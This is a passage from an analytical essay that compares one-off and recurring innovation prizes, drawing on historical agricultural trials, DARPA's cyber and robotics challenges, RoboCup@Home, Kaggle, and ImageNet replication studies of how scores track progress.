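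Two versions of the paper's abstract differ on how much of the increase in innovation was redirected effort. In the 2011 draft, redirection "cannot" explain the increase, and *Economics of Innovation* (2012), a blog post about the published article, quotes the same wording. In the abstract in a bibliography entry for Brunt, Lerner and Nicholas (2012), in *Inducement prizes and innovation*, redirection can "only be partly" responsible. The second wording is safer, given how uncertain the estimates are. Challenge Works treats the study as confirmation that prizes raised total innovation, which is more than the tests can support.

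### Notice, repetition and plateaus

The agricultural shows were annual, but during the rotation each type of machine came up only once every three years. A plough maker in 1856 could work out when the next plough trials would be, whereas under the earlier system the Society had announced its choices only a year ahead. Brunt and colleagues think this longer notice explains why entry and patenting responded more strongly in those years. This is plausible, but they could not test it separately because the notice period and the method of choosing categories changed together.

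If they are right, the interval between editions should depend on how long an entrant needs to build something new. A yearly contest for machines that take three years to develop will mostly attract machines that already exist, while holding it every three years gives people time to build new ones. For software that a team can rewrite in a few months, one year may be enough.

In 1868 a report in the Society's journal complained that the rotation made improvements wait perhaps two years for the Society's attention. By the 1870s the Society believed that progress in some categories had levelled off. It partly blamed the rotation, which treated every kind of machine much alike whether or not it still had room to improve. The Society then dropped the fixed order and went back to choosing targets.

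One of those targets shows how hard it is to judge whether a prize produced work that would not otherwise have been done. In 1876 the Society sent a representative to an exhibition in Philadelphia, where the harvesting machines of the American manufacturer Cyrus McCormick could already bind the cut corn automatically. The Society then offered a gold medal for a sheaf-binding machine at its 1877 show in Liverpool. The judges found none of the entries good enough, including McCormick's, so the competition stayed open, and an improved McCormick machine won in Bristol the following year. The prize may well have led him to adapt his machine to British crops, but the machine existed before the prize was offered.

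Repeating the trials was also expensive for the Society. In 1878 they cost about £2,000 a year, roughly 15% of all the prize money the Society awarded in a century. Cost was a major reason it later held fewer competitions.

### Evidence from modern contests

No modern prize has a record as long as the Royal Agricultural Society's. In *How effective are prizes at spurring innovation?*, a review for the research organisation Rethink Priorities, Kudymowa, Tsai and Hird (2022) found only one study that tried to establish whether prizes announced in advance had a causal effect on innovation itself, and it covered the Society's prizes. They trust its conclusion that the effect was positive, but doubt that findings about Victorian farm machinery apply much to prizes today.

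Most of the evidence on large modern prizes comes from case studies. In one, summarised by Challenge Works, Kay (2011) studied two space contests and concluded that the Ansari XPRIZE sped up research already under way, while the Northrop Grumman Lunar Lander Challenge prompted new work in a narrow field where nobody had been active. Speeding up an invention is worth less than creating one, because a prize that brings a machine forward by two years gives the public only two extra years of using it.

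Kay also found that 18 of the 26 Ansari teams were newcomers to the field or otherwise unconventional, and that publicity and credibility often mattered more to such teams than money. These teams are the most likely source of work that would not otherwise have been done, since an aerospace company might have pursued the same technology anyway. But Kay had no comparison group and so could not measure how much the teams would have done without the prize.

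The study by Murray and colleagues (2012) has the same limitation. They used observation, interviews and surveys to study the Progressive Automotive XPRIZE, a $10 million contest for cars that could travel 100 miles on the energy in a gallon of petrol. These methods can show why teams entered and how the rules worked in practice, but not what the teams would have built without the prize. Kudymowa and colleagues count it among the studies that found prestige a stronger incentive than cash. In a later article, Burstein and Murray called modern innovation prizes "a scholarly mystery" because neither economic theory nor the data explain when to use them.

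Sigurdson's 2021 dissertation, as described by Kudymowa and colleagues, used data on more than 1,600 people to compare scientists who took part in DARPA's 2005 desert race with similar scientists who did not. Over the next ten years, participants worked with 31% more co-authors a year than the others and were more likely to publish with people from other disciplines. This is good evidence that the race changed how researchers worked together, although scientists who chose to enter may already have been more inclined to collaborate. It is little evidence of whether driverless vehicles arrived sooner.

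Evidence on awards for past work, such as scientific medals, is stronger, but these awards may also displace other work. Jin, Ma and Uzzi (2021) found that scientific topics whose researchers had won prizes had 40% more publications and 37% more newcomers than similar topics five to ten years later. The newcomers presumably left other topics. Another study in the review found that researchers working on subjects close to a prizewinner's lost citations, except in neglected fields. These findings may satisfy a funder who wants to draw scientists to a neglected problem, but they don't show that prizes increase the total amount of science.

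Advocates often cite how much contestants spend as evidence that prizes work. Kudymowa and colleagues collected estimates from 2 to 50 times the prize money, and they guess that spending on a typical large prize is between 2 and 10 times. These figures are rough. One source puts spending on the Ansari XPRIZE at 40 times the purse, about four times the foundation's own count. For the Royal Agricultural Society, the review reports that development cost three times the prizes paid, but the 2011 draft compares the prizes with the sale price of a single machine.

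Even an accurate figure for contestants' spending would not measure how much work a prize created, because it includes money that teams would have spent anyway. Suppose that contestants spend $20 million competing for a $2 million prize, and that they would have spent $15 million of that without the prize. The new spending is $5 million, or two and a half times the prize, although an advocate could report that the prize attracted ten times its value. Some of the $5 million may also have come from other useful projects.

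### One-off and recurring contests compared

None of these studies directly compares one-off contests with recurring ones. Brunt's team and Khan both studied annual series, so the best historical evidence for and against prizes is about recurring contests. Claims about large one-off prizes rest mainly on case studies.

Two contests that Kay studied come closest to a comparison of one-off and recurring prizes. The Ansari XPRIZE had one goal and one winner, while the Lunar Lander Challenge ran from 2006 to 2009 and was the one that prompted entirely new work. But the Ansari purse was five times as large, its rules were more open and its technology was different. Any of these differences could account for the result.

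Hofstetter and colleagues, whose study is also in the Rethink Priorities review, combined an online experiment with data on 260 innovation contests. In a single contest, giving all the money to the winner produced more novel ideas than sharing it out. When one contest followed another, people who had won nothing in the first put less effort into the second, and their ideas were less innovative. A sponsor who plans a series therefore has a reason to spread the prizes more widely. The study does not show whether a series would achieve more than a single large contest with the same budget.

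To find out, a sponsor would need to assign comparable problems at random to one large prize, a recurring competition with the same total budget over the same number of years, or no contest. Without the last group, the sponsor could learn which form works better but not whether either creates new work. Researchers would have to record activity on each problem before the announcement, and afterwards count results that anyone can observe outside the contest, such as products, patents or software in use. They would also need to track the contestants' other projects to see what people dropped or postponed to enter.

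The main obstacle is the number of problems the trial would need. If the standard deviation of output across problems is about half the mean, the standard formula gives about 98 problems in each group for an 80% chance of detecting a 20% difference between the two forms. At $10 million per problem, the two prize groups alone would cost nearly $2 billion. Measuring output before as well as after would reduce the number of problems needed, but a trial with large prizes would still be too expensive for almost any funder.

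A randomised trial would be feasible with small software contests. Graff Zivin and Lyons have already run one on how to divide a $15,000 purse, and with purses of that size, two groups of 98 problems would cost about $3 million in prizes. The results might not carry over to spacecraft or carbon removal, where entry costs are much higher. In those fields, a sponsor with several contests to run could fix the order of topics years in advance, as the Royal Agricultural Society did, but draw lots to set it. Researchers could then compare each topic's contest years with its other years without worrying that the sponsor had picked topics that were already improving.

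## What remains after a competition ends

The new work a contest produces can be wasted if the results are lost when the teams disband. Supporters of recurring series expect this to happen after one-off challenges, since nobody has a reason to keep a machine running once the final is over.

At the 2018 World Robot Summit in Tokyo, sixteen teams entered robots that picked industrial parts out of bins and assembled them into a small motor unit with a drive belt. In *Robots Assembling Machines*, von Drigalski, Schlette and colleagues (2019) write that the knowledge teams gain "often dissipates" after a contest, because members leave and those who remain struggle to find somewhere to publish. The researchers knew of only one team that had published an article about its system.

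Their survey results are more encouraging. All nine teams that replied wanted to keep using what they had built. One small company, Robotic Materials, turned its sensor-equipped gripper into a product. But seven teams did not reply, and a team's plans soon after a contest are weak evidence of what it will do. Some of the knowledge is also hard to write down. The only team to complete the belt drive needed 50 minutes and seven restarts during the contest, but less than 20 minutes at an exhibition the next day. Much of that improvement probably came from small adjustments to one machine.

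The Summit's organisers held a second edition in 2021, so knowledge can also be lost between the editions of a recurring competition, especially when the teams consist of students who graduate. CASP reduces this loss by publishing its contestants' methods in a journal after each round.

### The Cyber Grand Challenge

Computer security offers a closer comparison, because DARPA ran a contest once and Chinese organisers then repeated the format. DARPA's Cyber Grand Challenge called for machines that could find, exploit and repair software flaws without human help. At the final in Las Vegas on 4 August 2016, seven teams competed for nearly $4 million in front of 5,000 people (DARPA, *"Mayhem" Declared Preliminary Winner of Historic Cyber Grand Challenge*, 2016).

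*Robot Hacking Games* (Cary, 2021), a study for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, describes the format. Each machine had to protect its own server and attack the others. It earned points for successful attacks and for repairing flaws while keeping its programs running well. The scoreboard changed after every five-minute round. To keep the task manageable, DARPA used programs written for its own simplified operating system.

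The winner, Mayhem, earned $2 million for ForAllSecure, a company from Carnegie Mellon University. Mayhem then competed against 14 human teams in the capture-the-flag contest at the DEF CON hacker conference. It was ahead of two of them for a while but finished last.

DARPA never planned a second Cyber Grand Challenge. Cary explains that the agency uses grand challenges to stimulate a field and find its best technology at one moment. It continued the research in separate programmes, one on repairing software and another on people and machines searching for flaws together. Cary thinks this removed the goal that had brought the security community together. In a commentary on Cary's *Robot Hacking Games*, the security expert Bruce Schneier calls DARPA's failure to repeat the event inexplicable.

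ForAllSecure won a Pentagon contract the year after the contest. In May 2020, ForAllSecure (2020) announced a contract worth up to $45 million to supply Mayhem to several branches of the US military. By then the company described Mayhem as a fuzzing product, which finds flaws by running a program on huge numbers of unusual inputs. The part of the 2016 machine that found flaws had a market, but according to Cary, automatic repair was still not trustworthy enough to use unsupervised.

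In 2025 the security company Bugcrowd bought the firm, by then renamed Mayhem Security. CRN's *Bugcrowd Acquires Mayhem Security To Boost Autonomous App Testing* reports that all 11 employees moved to Bugcrowd and that the company was founded in 2012, before the contest. The prize therefore helped an existing firm find customers.

People also carried the work forward. Carnegie Mellon University's *CMU Spinoff Wins $2 Million in Cyber Attack Challenge* names Tyler Nighswander as a member of the winning team. Nine years later he was with Theori, which came third in DARPA's next hacking contest. Shellphish, a university hacking group, reached the finals of both contests. In follow-on research, Galois, a software company, won an $8.6 million DARPA contract for a tool combining human and machine analysis, with the security firm Trail of Bits as a partner. Trail of Bits later came second in DARPA's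 new contest.

### The Robot Hacking Games

Chinese officials had followed the American contest since DARPA announced it. Xu Guibao, a senior manager at a government think tank, compared Mayhem's brief lead over human teams to the victory of DeepMind's AlphaGo over the Go champion Lee Sedol a few months earlier. In 2017 Xu urged China to speed up work on robots for attack, defence and repair.

The first Robot Hacking Game took place in Wuhan later that year. Like the American final, it tested machines on finding, exploiting and repairing flaws, and the teams decorated their server racks in the same style. Three of the 22 teams came from abroad, including a finalist from 2016. The National University of Defense Technology, a military academy, won. A source told Cary that one Chinese team had copied code published by an American contestant and hoped it would work. That team did not win, but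 the story shows how quickly published code can spread to strangers.

By 2021 China had held at least seven of these competitions, or at least a dozen counting preliminary rounds. It also holds contests for human hackers, and the Atlantic Council's *China Cybersecurity Technology & Innovation* counts 129 of those since 2004. The company IntegrityTech hosted all the machine contests and owns the format. Winners received only about $50,000 because government policy limits prizes at events with official involvement. Universities and companies still had a political reason to enter, since party committees could encourage them and the leadership had made the technology a priority.

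Military involvement grew. The Ministry of State Security, China's main civilian intelligence service, and the education ministry steered the first three events. The army's Information Engineering University then helped oversee one for college students, and in 2021 a laboratory under the army's weapons-development department ran another. That event added a format in which teams of two people and a machine competed against each other. An organiser who repeats a contest can try such variations, while DARPA needed a separate research programme to explore the same idea.

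| | Cyber Grand Challenge | Robot Hacking Games |
|---|---|---|
| Events | One final, 2016 | At least seven competitions, 2017–2021 |
| Organisers | DARPA | IntegrityTech, with state and later military bodies in charge |
| Winner's prize | $2m | About $50,000 |
| Teams and people | Some contestants returned in the 2020s | A regular meeting point for universities, companies and military laboratories |
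| Tools | Mayhem, in use at the Pentagon as a flaw-finder | Separate tools; no complete system by 2021 |
| Firms | ForAllSecure won contracts; others sold their systems | A host company that owns the format |

The table shows more products from the one-off contest and more institutions from the series. Secrecy may explain some of that difference, since a private American company announces its contracts, whereas an army that adopts a tool from a contest has no reason to say so. Cary shows that the Chinese military was well placed to pick out tools and people, but gives no example of a tool that went from these games into military use.

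The comparison also cannot separate the effect of repetition from that of political pressure. Without a mandate from the leadership, prizes of $50,000 a year might not have kept anyone working on the problem. And as far as the public record shows, neither country had a working system for the whole cycle of finding, attacking and repairing by 2021, despite five years of repeated competitions in one and a single final in the other.

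### DARPA returns to the problem

In 2023 DARPA launched another contest, the AI Cyber Challenge, which ran for two years with one semifinal and one final. *ATLANTIS* (2025), the winning team's paper on its system, calls the 2016 event a proof of concept on "a contrived computer architecture". The new contest used real open-source software, the freely available code that much of the internet, health care and energy systems depend on. DARPA also required finalists to publish their systems and promised support for commercial use afterwards.

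The fullest account of the contest is *SoK* (Zhang, Park and colleagues, 2026), written partly by members of several teams and of the company that ran the contest for DARPA. Forty-two teams entered and seven reached the final. For about 143 hours, the finalists' systems worked without human help on copies of real programs in which the organisers had planted 63 flaws. Each team could spend up to $85,000 on cloud computing and $50,000 on commercial language models. Systems earned points for proving a flaw existed by triggering it, and more for repairing it. Faster answers scored higher.

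In the final of DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge, Team Atlanta, led by the Georgia Institute of Technology, won $4 million with 392.8 points. Trail of Bits won $3 million with 219.4 points, and Theori won $1.5 million with 210.7. Together, the finalists found 54 of the 63 planted flaws (86%) and repaired 43 (68%), according to DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025). In the semifinal a year earlier, teams found 37% and repaired 25%.

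Zhang and colleagues attribute most of the winner's lead to reliability. Trail of Bits and Theori stopped scoring partway through, probably after a project whose compiled files took up about a terabyte of storage and could crash a system that managed it poorly. When Zhang and colleagues tried standard methods on the planted flaws, a single method could find or repair about half of them. They estimate that a system applying those methods reliably would have finished in the top three. After the competition, an engineering achievement of this kind is useful to others only if they can run it.

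DARPA also publicised a cost of about $152 per task, and compared it with the rewards that companies pay for reports of flaws, which run from hundreds to hundreds of thousands of dollars. The comparison favours the systems because DARPA's *AIxCC Main Stage Presentation* counts any successful submission as a task, including a verdict on somebody else's warning. The teams spent $359,000 in total on computing and language models, or about $8,300 for each planted flaw that at least one team repaired. That figure overstates what a single user would spend, since seven teams were duplicating each other's work, but it leaves out the cost of building the systems, toward which DARPA had given each finalist $2 million before the final.

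The systems also found flaws that nobody had planted. DARPA first announced 18, and Zhang and colleagues later counted 25, of which the systems had repaired 12. Woeste reports in *Hack to the Future* that independent engineers reproduced 27, but that some were not security problems by the projects' own standards. For example, the maintainers of one project tell users to expect its software to fail on bad documents.

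### Code that nobody else could run

All seven teams published their systems, as the rules required. More than half a year later, Chin, Kim and colleagues reported in *OSS-CRS* that the systems were "largely unusable outside their original teams". They examined the code and found three causes. Each team had built its own version of the same supporting software, such as the part that tracks spending on language models. Each system relied on the contest's cloud environment, which the organisers had shut down. The systems also had no interfaces for separating their parts, so nobody could connect one team's flaw-finder to another team's repair tool. The winning system needed more than 20 cloud machines and 42 terabytes of storage.

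Four teams had added a way to run their systems locally, or at least instructions for doing so. Chin and colleagues wrote a common framework that runs on one machine and can hold systems from different teams. They moved the winning system into it and found ten new flaws, three of them serious, in eight projects. The Open Source Security Foundation, an industry body that supports open-source software, took over the framework in April 2026, as Diecks (2026) reports in *From AIxCC to OpenSSF*. The foundation also hosts FuzzingBrain, the system that came fourth, and has accepted a third tool.

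Woeste gives the results since the final:

| Team | Flaws found since the contest | Confirmed or repaired |
|---|---|---|
| FuzzingBrain | 62 in 26 projects | 43 confirmed, 36 of them repaired |
| Team Atlanta | 25 in 16 projects | 9 repaired, 8 more confirmed |
| 42-b3yond-6ug | 12 related to the Linux kernel, 10 elsewhere | Not given |

This is far more documented use than the 2016 contest produced in its first year. But in every row, the team using the system is the one that built it, and Team Atlanta's own members also wrote the new framework they used. Publication has let the builders continue their work in public, but there is less evidence that other people have used their tools.

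Maintainers of open-source software may also be reluctant to accept reports of flaws found in a competition. Chin and colleagues recall that curl, a widely used program for transferring data, ended its reward scheme after AI-written reports overwhelmed its reviewers. The foundation brought in outside engineers to check every report from the contest before a maintainer saw it, and in several cases they included a fix. DARPA helped fund this work, which needs funding each time.

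DARPA and its partner, the government health-research agency ARPA-H, set aside another $1.4 million to integrate the teams' technology with critical software. According to The Record's *AI Cyber Challenge winners at DEF CON 2025* (2025), teams receive the money only if they show that they have deployed it. The condition is sensible because it pays for use rather than another demonstration, but the sum is less than 5% of the contest's prize pot, which Woeste puts at $30.5 million.

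The code may also become outdated quickly. Zhang and colleagues expect stronger models, such as Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview of 2026, to let future systems do the same job with simpler designs. They still consider the contest's methods of combining language models with older tools useful, because models make mistakes that conventional tests can catch.

### Where the Grand Challenge's people went

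The self-driving car is the usual example of a lasting result from a one-off contest. Von Drigalski and colleagues credit DARPA's races with establishing the research field, prompting numerous start-ups and eventually drawing in "every car manufacturer". Part of this claim is easy to document, because many leading contestants went on to run self-driving projects.

| Contestant | Part in the races | Later work |
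|---|---|---|
| Sebastian Thrun | Led Stanford's team | Started Google's self-driving project in 2009 |
| Chris Urmson | Technical leader at Carnegie Mellon | Joined Google's project in 2009 and later led it; co-founded Aurora in 2017 |
| Dmitri Dolgov | Worked on Stanford's 2007 car | Joined Google's project at the start; co-chief executive of its successor, Waymo, since 2021 |
| Anthony Levandowski | Built a self-balancing motorcycle | Joined Google's project; co-founded Otto, which Uber bought in 2016 |
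| Bryan Salesky | Led software for Carnegie Mellon's 2007 car | Worked at Google; co-founded Argo AI in 2016 |
| Dave Ferguson | Worked on route planning for the same car | Worked at Google; co-founded Nuro in 2016 |
| Jesse Levinson | Worked on Stanford's 2007 car | Co-founded Zoox in 2014, which Amazon bought in 2020 |
| Kyle Vogt | Student on MIT's team for the 2004 race | Co-founded Cruise in 2013, which General Motors bought in 2016 |

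Six of these eight people worked at Google, which started its self-driving car project little more than a year after the last race. The company paid for years of road testing before anyone could sell a ride. Waymo opened a driverless service to the public in Phoenix in October 2020, almost 13 years after the Urban Challenge. Without a rich employer in 2009, many of these people would probably have returned to university research or conventional robotics.

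Some of this expertise predated the races, as Carnegie Mellon had been building self-driving vans since the 1980s. The races added a shared problem and a public ranking that employers could use to decide whom to hire. They also brought graduate students and engineers from several universities to the same course, where they could compare solutions and get to know each other.

Suppliers benefited similarly. Velodyne went on to sell its spinning lidar to Google, whose early cars carried it on the roof. The firm later lost business to cheaper rivals and merged with one of them, Ouster, in 2023.

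The commercial record is mixed. Argo AI closed in 2022 when its backers, Ford and Volkswagen, stopped funding it, and General Motors stopped funding Cruise's robot taxis in December 2024. The military also missed the goal for unmanned vehicles that Congress had set for 2015. The technology went to a customer with money and patience rather than to the military, which had sponsored the competition.

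### The DARPA Robotics Challenge

DARPA tried to repeat this success with disaster-response robots after the 2011 Fukushima nuclear accident, in response to radiation keeping workers out of the damaged reactor buildings. After a virtual round and a set of trials in 2013, 23 teams met in Pomona, California, in June 2015. Each robot had an hour to drive a vehicle, get out of it, open a door, turn a valve, cut through a wall, do a surprise task, cross rubble and climb stairs. Human operators helped over a deliberately unreliable radio link.

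Three robots completed all eight tasks. DRC-Hubo, from the South Korean university KAIST, took just under 45 minutes and won $2 million. A team from the Institute for Human and Machine Cognition in Florida finished in about 50 minutes with Atlas, a humanoid that Boston Dynamics had built for DARPA. Carnegie Mellon's CHIMP took about 55 minutes. Many of the others fell over, and videos of the falls drew more attention than the winners did.

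None of the three went into regular service with emergency crews. The people and companies did better:

- **Employers.** Gill Pratt, who ran the contest for DARPA, became head of the new Toyota Research Institute within months of the final. Russ Tedrake, who had led MIT's team, joined him there.
- **KAIST's spin-off.** Researchers from the winning laboratory had founded Rainbow Robotics in 2011, before the contest began. In December 2024 Samsung announced that it would become the largest shareholder.
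- **Boston Dynamics.** Google bought the company in late 2013, and it passed to SoftBank and then, in 2021, to Hyundai. In 2024 it replaced the hydraulic Atlas with an electric one that Hyundai wants for its factories.
- **Schaft.** Google also bought this Japanese team in 2013. Its robot scored highest in that year's trials, but the team then withdrew from the final. Google's parent company closed it in 2018 without having put a robot on sale.

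Schaft shows the risk to funders of relying on a buyer. Schaft was the strongest team in the contest, but its acquisition took it out of the competition and kept its work private, and the owner later lost interest. A second edition of the contest would not have helped, because Schaft had already left the first.

For the virtual round, DARPA also funded the Open Source Robotics Foundation's work on Gazebo, a free robot simulator that outlasted all the robots. The foundation maintained ROS (the Robot Operating System), a free collection of software for connecting a robot's sensors, motors and programs.

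### How ROS spread through a series

RoboCup@Home, the household-robot league, is one of the few competitions where researchers have counted how a tool spread among regular contestants. Matamoros, Seib and colleagues (2019) report in *RoboCup@Home* that two teams used the Robot Operating System (ROS) in 2010 and ten used it in 2012. By 2014, 80% of participants used it. In 2018, every team in the open-platform division, where teams may bring any robot, said it would use ROS.

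When the league began in 2006, teams chose among half a dozen systems or wrote their own. A team with its own software had to maintain it and write every new feature itself. ROS offered ready-made drivers and algorithms and supported many programming languages, and paid developers worked on it. A team could watch rivals use ROS at one tournament, switch to it, and return with a working robot the next year.

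ROS was developed outside the series by Willow Garage, a private robotics laboratory in California, before the foundation took it over. Robotics laboratories everywhere were adopting it in the same years, so the league's figures show how fast it spread among contestants but not how much the contest contributed. At the World Robot Summit, where most teams that answered the survey had built new systems from scratch, four of the eight that described their robots used ROS at least in part. If half of a less established group also used it, the league may have helped turn a common tool into a universal one among its teams, which lets them exchange code without rewriting it.

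By contrast, the seven finalists in the AI Cyber Challenge each built the same supporting software, and five of them used the same free tool for routing requests to language models. They had no second edition in which to settle on a common system, and Chin and colleagues afterwards wrote a framework to try to provide one.

### Repetition or a buyer

Of everything a competition leaves behind, trained people seem to depend least on its being held again. Contestants from the desert races, the Robotics Challenge and the Cyber Grand Challenge took their skills into later jobs, and a single public result was enough for employers to find them. This works when an industry or a well-funded laboratory is hiring. In a field with no such employer, students leave for other work, and a regular contest may be the only way for experienced team members to train new ones before they go.

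Code from either kind of contest needs a maintainer. Willow Garage and then a foundation maintained ROS, and the league kept supplying users. A second AI Cyber Challenge would have given teams a reason to keep their systems working, but perhaps only in the contest's cloud environment, which would not have helped a volunteer with one computer. Repetition helps most with agreeing on common tools, because contestants can switch after seeing what worked. The sponsor of a one-off challenge can get part of this benefit by providing common tools at the start, as DARPA did with Gazebo.

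Firms that come out of a competition depend mostly on having a buyer. ForAllSecure had the Pentagon, and the self-driving companies had Google and the carmakers. A recurring competition can sometimes be the market itself, as RoboCup is for Booster Robotics, but a few dozen teams a year will support only a small manufacturer. In the Robot Hacking Games, the state is both the host and the likely customer, so contestants do not have to look for a buyer.

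Customers outside the contest are the hardest to get, and repeating the contest does little to attract them. Mayhem kept its military users by doing the one part of the 2016 task that they trusted it to do. Open-source maintainers want verified reports and repairs that fit their project, which a contest's score measures only partly. Zhang and colleagues found that 16% to 21% of the repairs submitted by even the more accurate finalists were wrong, although many wrong repairs pass automatic tests. The sponsor of a one-off contest can pay for repairs to be checked afterwards, while the organisers of a series can add checking to the next year's rules. DARPA helped to fund such checking after the AI Cyber Challenge for the real flaws found in it.

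## Whether scores from successive years measure progress

Supporters of recurring competitions also value the record of scores that a series produces. A funder can plot the best score from each edition to see whether a field is still improving, as with ImageNet's falling error rates. But the curve can mislead, because a score depends on the test as well as the entry. Organisers may change the tasks or the scoring between editions (rule drift). The best entries may come so close to the maximum score that the contest no longer separates them (saturation). Contestants may also tune their entries to one particular test, so that their scores overstate how well they would do on new cases (overfitting).

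### Household robots, 2015 to 2017

Matamoros and colleagues, who had been contestants and referees in RoboCup@Home since 2007, listed the league's best results as percentages of the points available.

| Year | Navigation test | Best score | Manipulation test | Best score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2015 | Navigation | 23.5% | Manipulation | 42.5% |
| 2016 | Navigation | 62.0% | Manipulation | 26.3% |
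| 2017 | Help me carry | 72.5% | Storing groceries / setting a table | 6.0% / 5.1% |

Matamoros and colleagues argue that the scores cannot show overall progress, because the organisers adjust the rules, points and difficulty every year and referees don't always judge in the same way. The robots' scores rose for navigation and fell for picking things up, but this doesn't establish that their abilities changed in the same way.

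In 2017 household chores replaced the separate manipulation test. Hardly any team tried to move an object in the groceries test, and in the table test every team chose easy-to-grasp items and did not attempt the cutlery or the pouring. The 6% therefore reflects what teams chose to attempt as well as what their robots could do.

The 72.5% is even harder to interpret. Navigation earned at most 110 of the 390 points in Help me carry, so a robot could have reached that score with almost no navigation points. The five best percentages for this test are also the same as those listed for that year's speech test, which suggests a copying error in one of the lists.

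A model from image recognition shows how little the scores alone can settle. Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019), in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, give each program a skill *s* and each image a difficulty *d*, and set the chance of success at

Φ(s − d)

where Φ is the cumulative probability of the standard bell curve. When skill equals difficulty the chance is 50%, and one unit more skill raises it to 84%. If the share of points stands in for the chance of success, the robots' manipulation skill was 0.19 units below the difficulty of the task in 2015 and 1.55 units below it in 2017.

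If skill rose by half a unit a year in both areas, the manipulation tasks became about 2.4 units harder over the two years and the navigation tasks about 0.3 units easier. If skill did not change, the manipulation tasks became 1.4 units harder and the navigation tasks 1.3 units easier. The scores fit both assumptions equally well because they depend only on the gap between skill and difficulty.

Matamoros and colleagues therefore compare what robots could do in different years. In 2007 a robot drove in a straight line to a marked box on the floor and tried to grasp it. In 2013 another robot opened a bottle of beer and handed it to the league's founder. Matamoros and colleagues also suspect that manipulation has stagnated since 2013, so part of the fall in scores may be real. Teams had shown impressive feats in open demonstrations, where they could calibrate the robot at the last minute, but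 few teams managed these feats once the organisers made them standard tests.

Scores can also understate progress. The league has not given points for moving from one room to another since 2014, so later totals do not include that skill. Repeating one unchanged task in every edition would give organisers a fixed point of comparison, but it would take up some contest time.

More realistic tests make comparison harder still. *Benchmarking Robots for Everyday Environments* (Memmesheimer, Overbeck and colleagues, 2026) evaluated two cleaning robots and a library assistant over three years, moving from controlled conditions to public operation. The project developed a shared procedure for choosing measures, but direct numerical comparison between the three uses remained limited. Competitions make comparisons fair by using structured, repeatable scenarios, but this also makes their results a weaker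 guide to how robots work in a real park or library.

### How much do contestants tune to the test?

An organiser can avoid rule drift by keeping the same test, but contestants then have longer to adapt to it. Suppose a program classifies 80% of all possible cases correctly and the test has 1,000 cases. Luck typically moves its score by about 1.3 points in either direction. If a team submits 100 equally good versions whose errors are independent, the luckiest will score about 83%, and the team will choose that one. With 10,000 cases, choosing the luckiest version gains only about one point. Versions of one program share most of their errors, so the real gain is usually smaller.

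*The Ladder* (Blum and Hardt, 2015) explains that contestants use earlier scores to design later entries, so the public score may stop being an unbiased estimate of how good an entry is. Kaggle tries to reduce this problem by limiting how often teams can submit and, to some extent, how precisely it reports scores. Blum and Hardt instead propose updating a team's public score only when a new entry is significantly better than the team's previous best.

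In *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning* (2019), Roelofs, Fridovich-Keil and colleagues studied how much tuning occurred in 120 Kaggle classification contests with at least 1,000 submissions each. They compared each entry's score on the public cases with its score on the hidden ones. Kaggle normally divides the cases at random, so consistently higher public scores would be a sign of tuning.

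They found little sign of a consistent gap between public and hidden scores. Thirty-four of the contests measured accuracy, the percentage of cases classified correctly. In 29 of these, the average gap was within roughly two percentage points, and the hidden score was higher about as often as the public one. The other five had defective tests. In one, the organisers had not split the cases at random. The other four had too few cases, including one whose 4,000 or so brain recordings came from only seven people.

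Tuning should show most clearly among the best entries, so Roelofs and colleagues also looked at the top 10% in each contest. In two of the four busiest accuracy contests, these entries' public and hidden scores differed by about one point, and in one of the two the hidden scores were higher. A stricter statistical test found more gaps than chance would produce, especially among top entries, so some tuning probably occurs. But one of these contests had nearly 200,000 test cases, enough to make even a trivial gap statistically significant. Roelofs and colleagues suggest using at least 10,000 test cases as a rule of thumb. *Kaggle Chronicles* (2025), a review of the platform's first 15 years, also finds that public and hidden scores generally move together, with large gaps in some contests.

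This is reassuring about a contest that lasts a few months and draws its hidden cases from the same source as its public ones, but it doesn't show what happens when a whole field works on one set of images for years.

### ImageNet with new photographs

Recht and colleagues tested this by building a second ImageNet test set. They took photographs uploaded to Flickr, the original source, in a similar period and paid online workers to label them under the original instructions. They then ran a wide range of published programs on 10,000 new images and compared the results with those on ImageNet's validation set, the images on which most researchers had developed and compared their programs.

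Every program did worse, by 11 to 14 percentage points in most cases. The best program's score fell from 83% to 72% with one guess per image, and from 96% to 90% with five. The five-guess score was about the level of the 2013 winner, so the drop was equal to roughly five years of progress.

The ranking hardly changed, however. AlexNet was 64th on both tests, and the leader on the old images came third on the new ones. The relationship was close to a straight line:

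new accuracy = 1.11 × old accuracy − 20.2 points

Two programs 10 points apart on the old images were about 11 points apart on the new ones. The older AlexNet lost 12.5 points on the new images, and the best program lost 10.7. If years of tuning had caused the drop, the newest programs should have lost the most, because their designers had the most earlier results to learn from.

Most of the drop seems to have come from the choice of photographs. At least ten workers looked at each candidate image and marked whether it showed the named object. Recht and colleagues made three test sets by requiring different levels of agreement. All the images were correctly labelled, yet average accuracy varied by 14 points:

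| How they chose the images | Average share of workers who selected an image | Change in accuracy from the original test |
|---|---|---|
| To match the original test's agreement | 73% | −11.8 points |
| At least 70% agreement for every image | 85% | −3.2 points |
| The images with the highest agreement | 93% | +2.1 points |

The 11.7-point drop is about the same as the range between all the neural networks in the study that came after AlexNet. Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2020) later showed in *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication* that even the matched set was not fairly matched. With so few workers per image, an unclear photograph could get a high rating by luck and enter the new test. After they remeasured the ratings and corrected for this bias, only about 3.6 of the 11.7 points remained unexplained.

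Recht and colleagues offer two possible reasons why a decade of work on the same images led to so little overfitting. Researchers tend to adopt a method only when it clearly beats the previous best, which works much like Blum and Hardt's rule. The programs are also similar to one another, so choosing the best one is not like choosing the luckiest of thousands of independent attempts. The data don't support one explanation over the other, and they don't rule out tuning that inflated every program's score by the same amount.

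For a funder, ImageNet's record is good evidence of which methods were better and that the field was advancing, but poor evidence of how accurate the programs were in absolute terms. The programs' average five-guess accuracy was 8 points lower on the matched new images, so the 2015 winner's lead of less than two points over a trained person depends on which photographs the organisers chose.

### Tests that wear out

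The winning error in ImageNet's last contest, in 2017, was only 0.74 percentage points lower than the year before, while accuracy with five guesses per image varied by 10 points across Recht and colleagues' three test sets. Further contests would probably have measured the quirks of the images and labels more than the quality of the programs.

Tests for language models can reach this stage quickly. Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, studied 60 of them and classed 29 as highly or very highly saturated. Their index compares the gap between the best and fifth-best models with the uncertainty in those scores:

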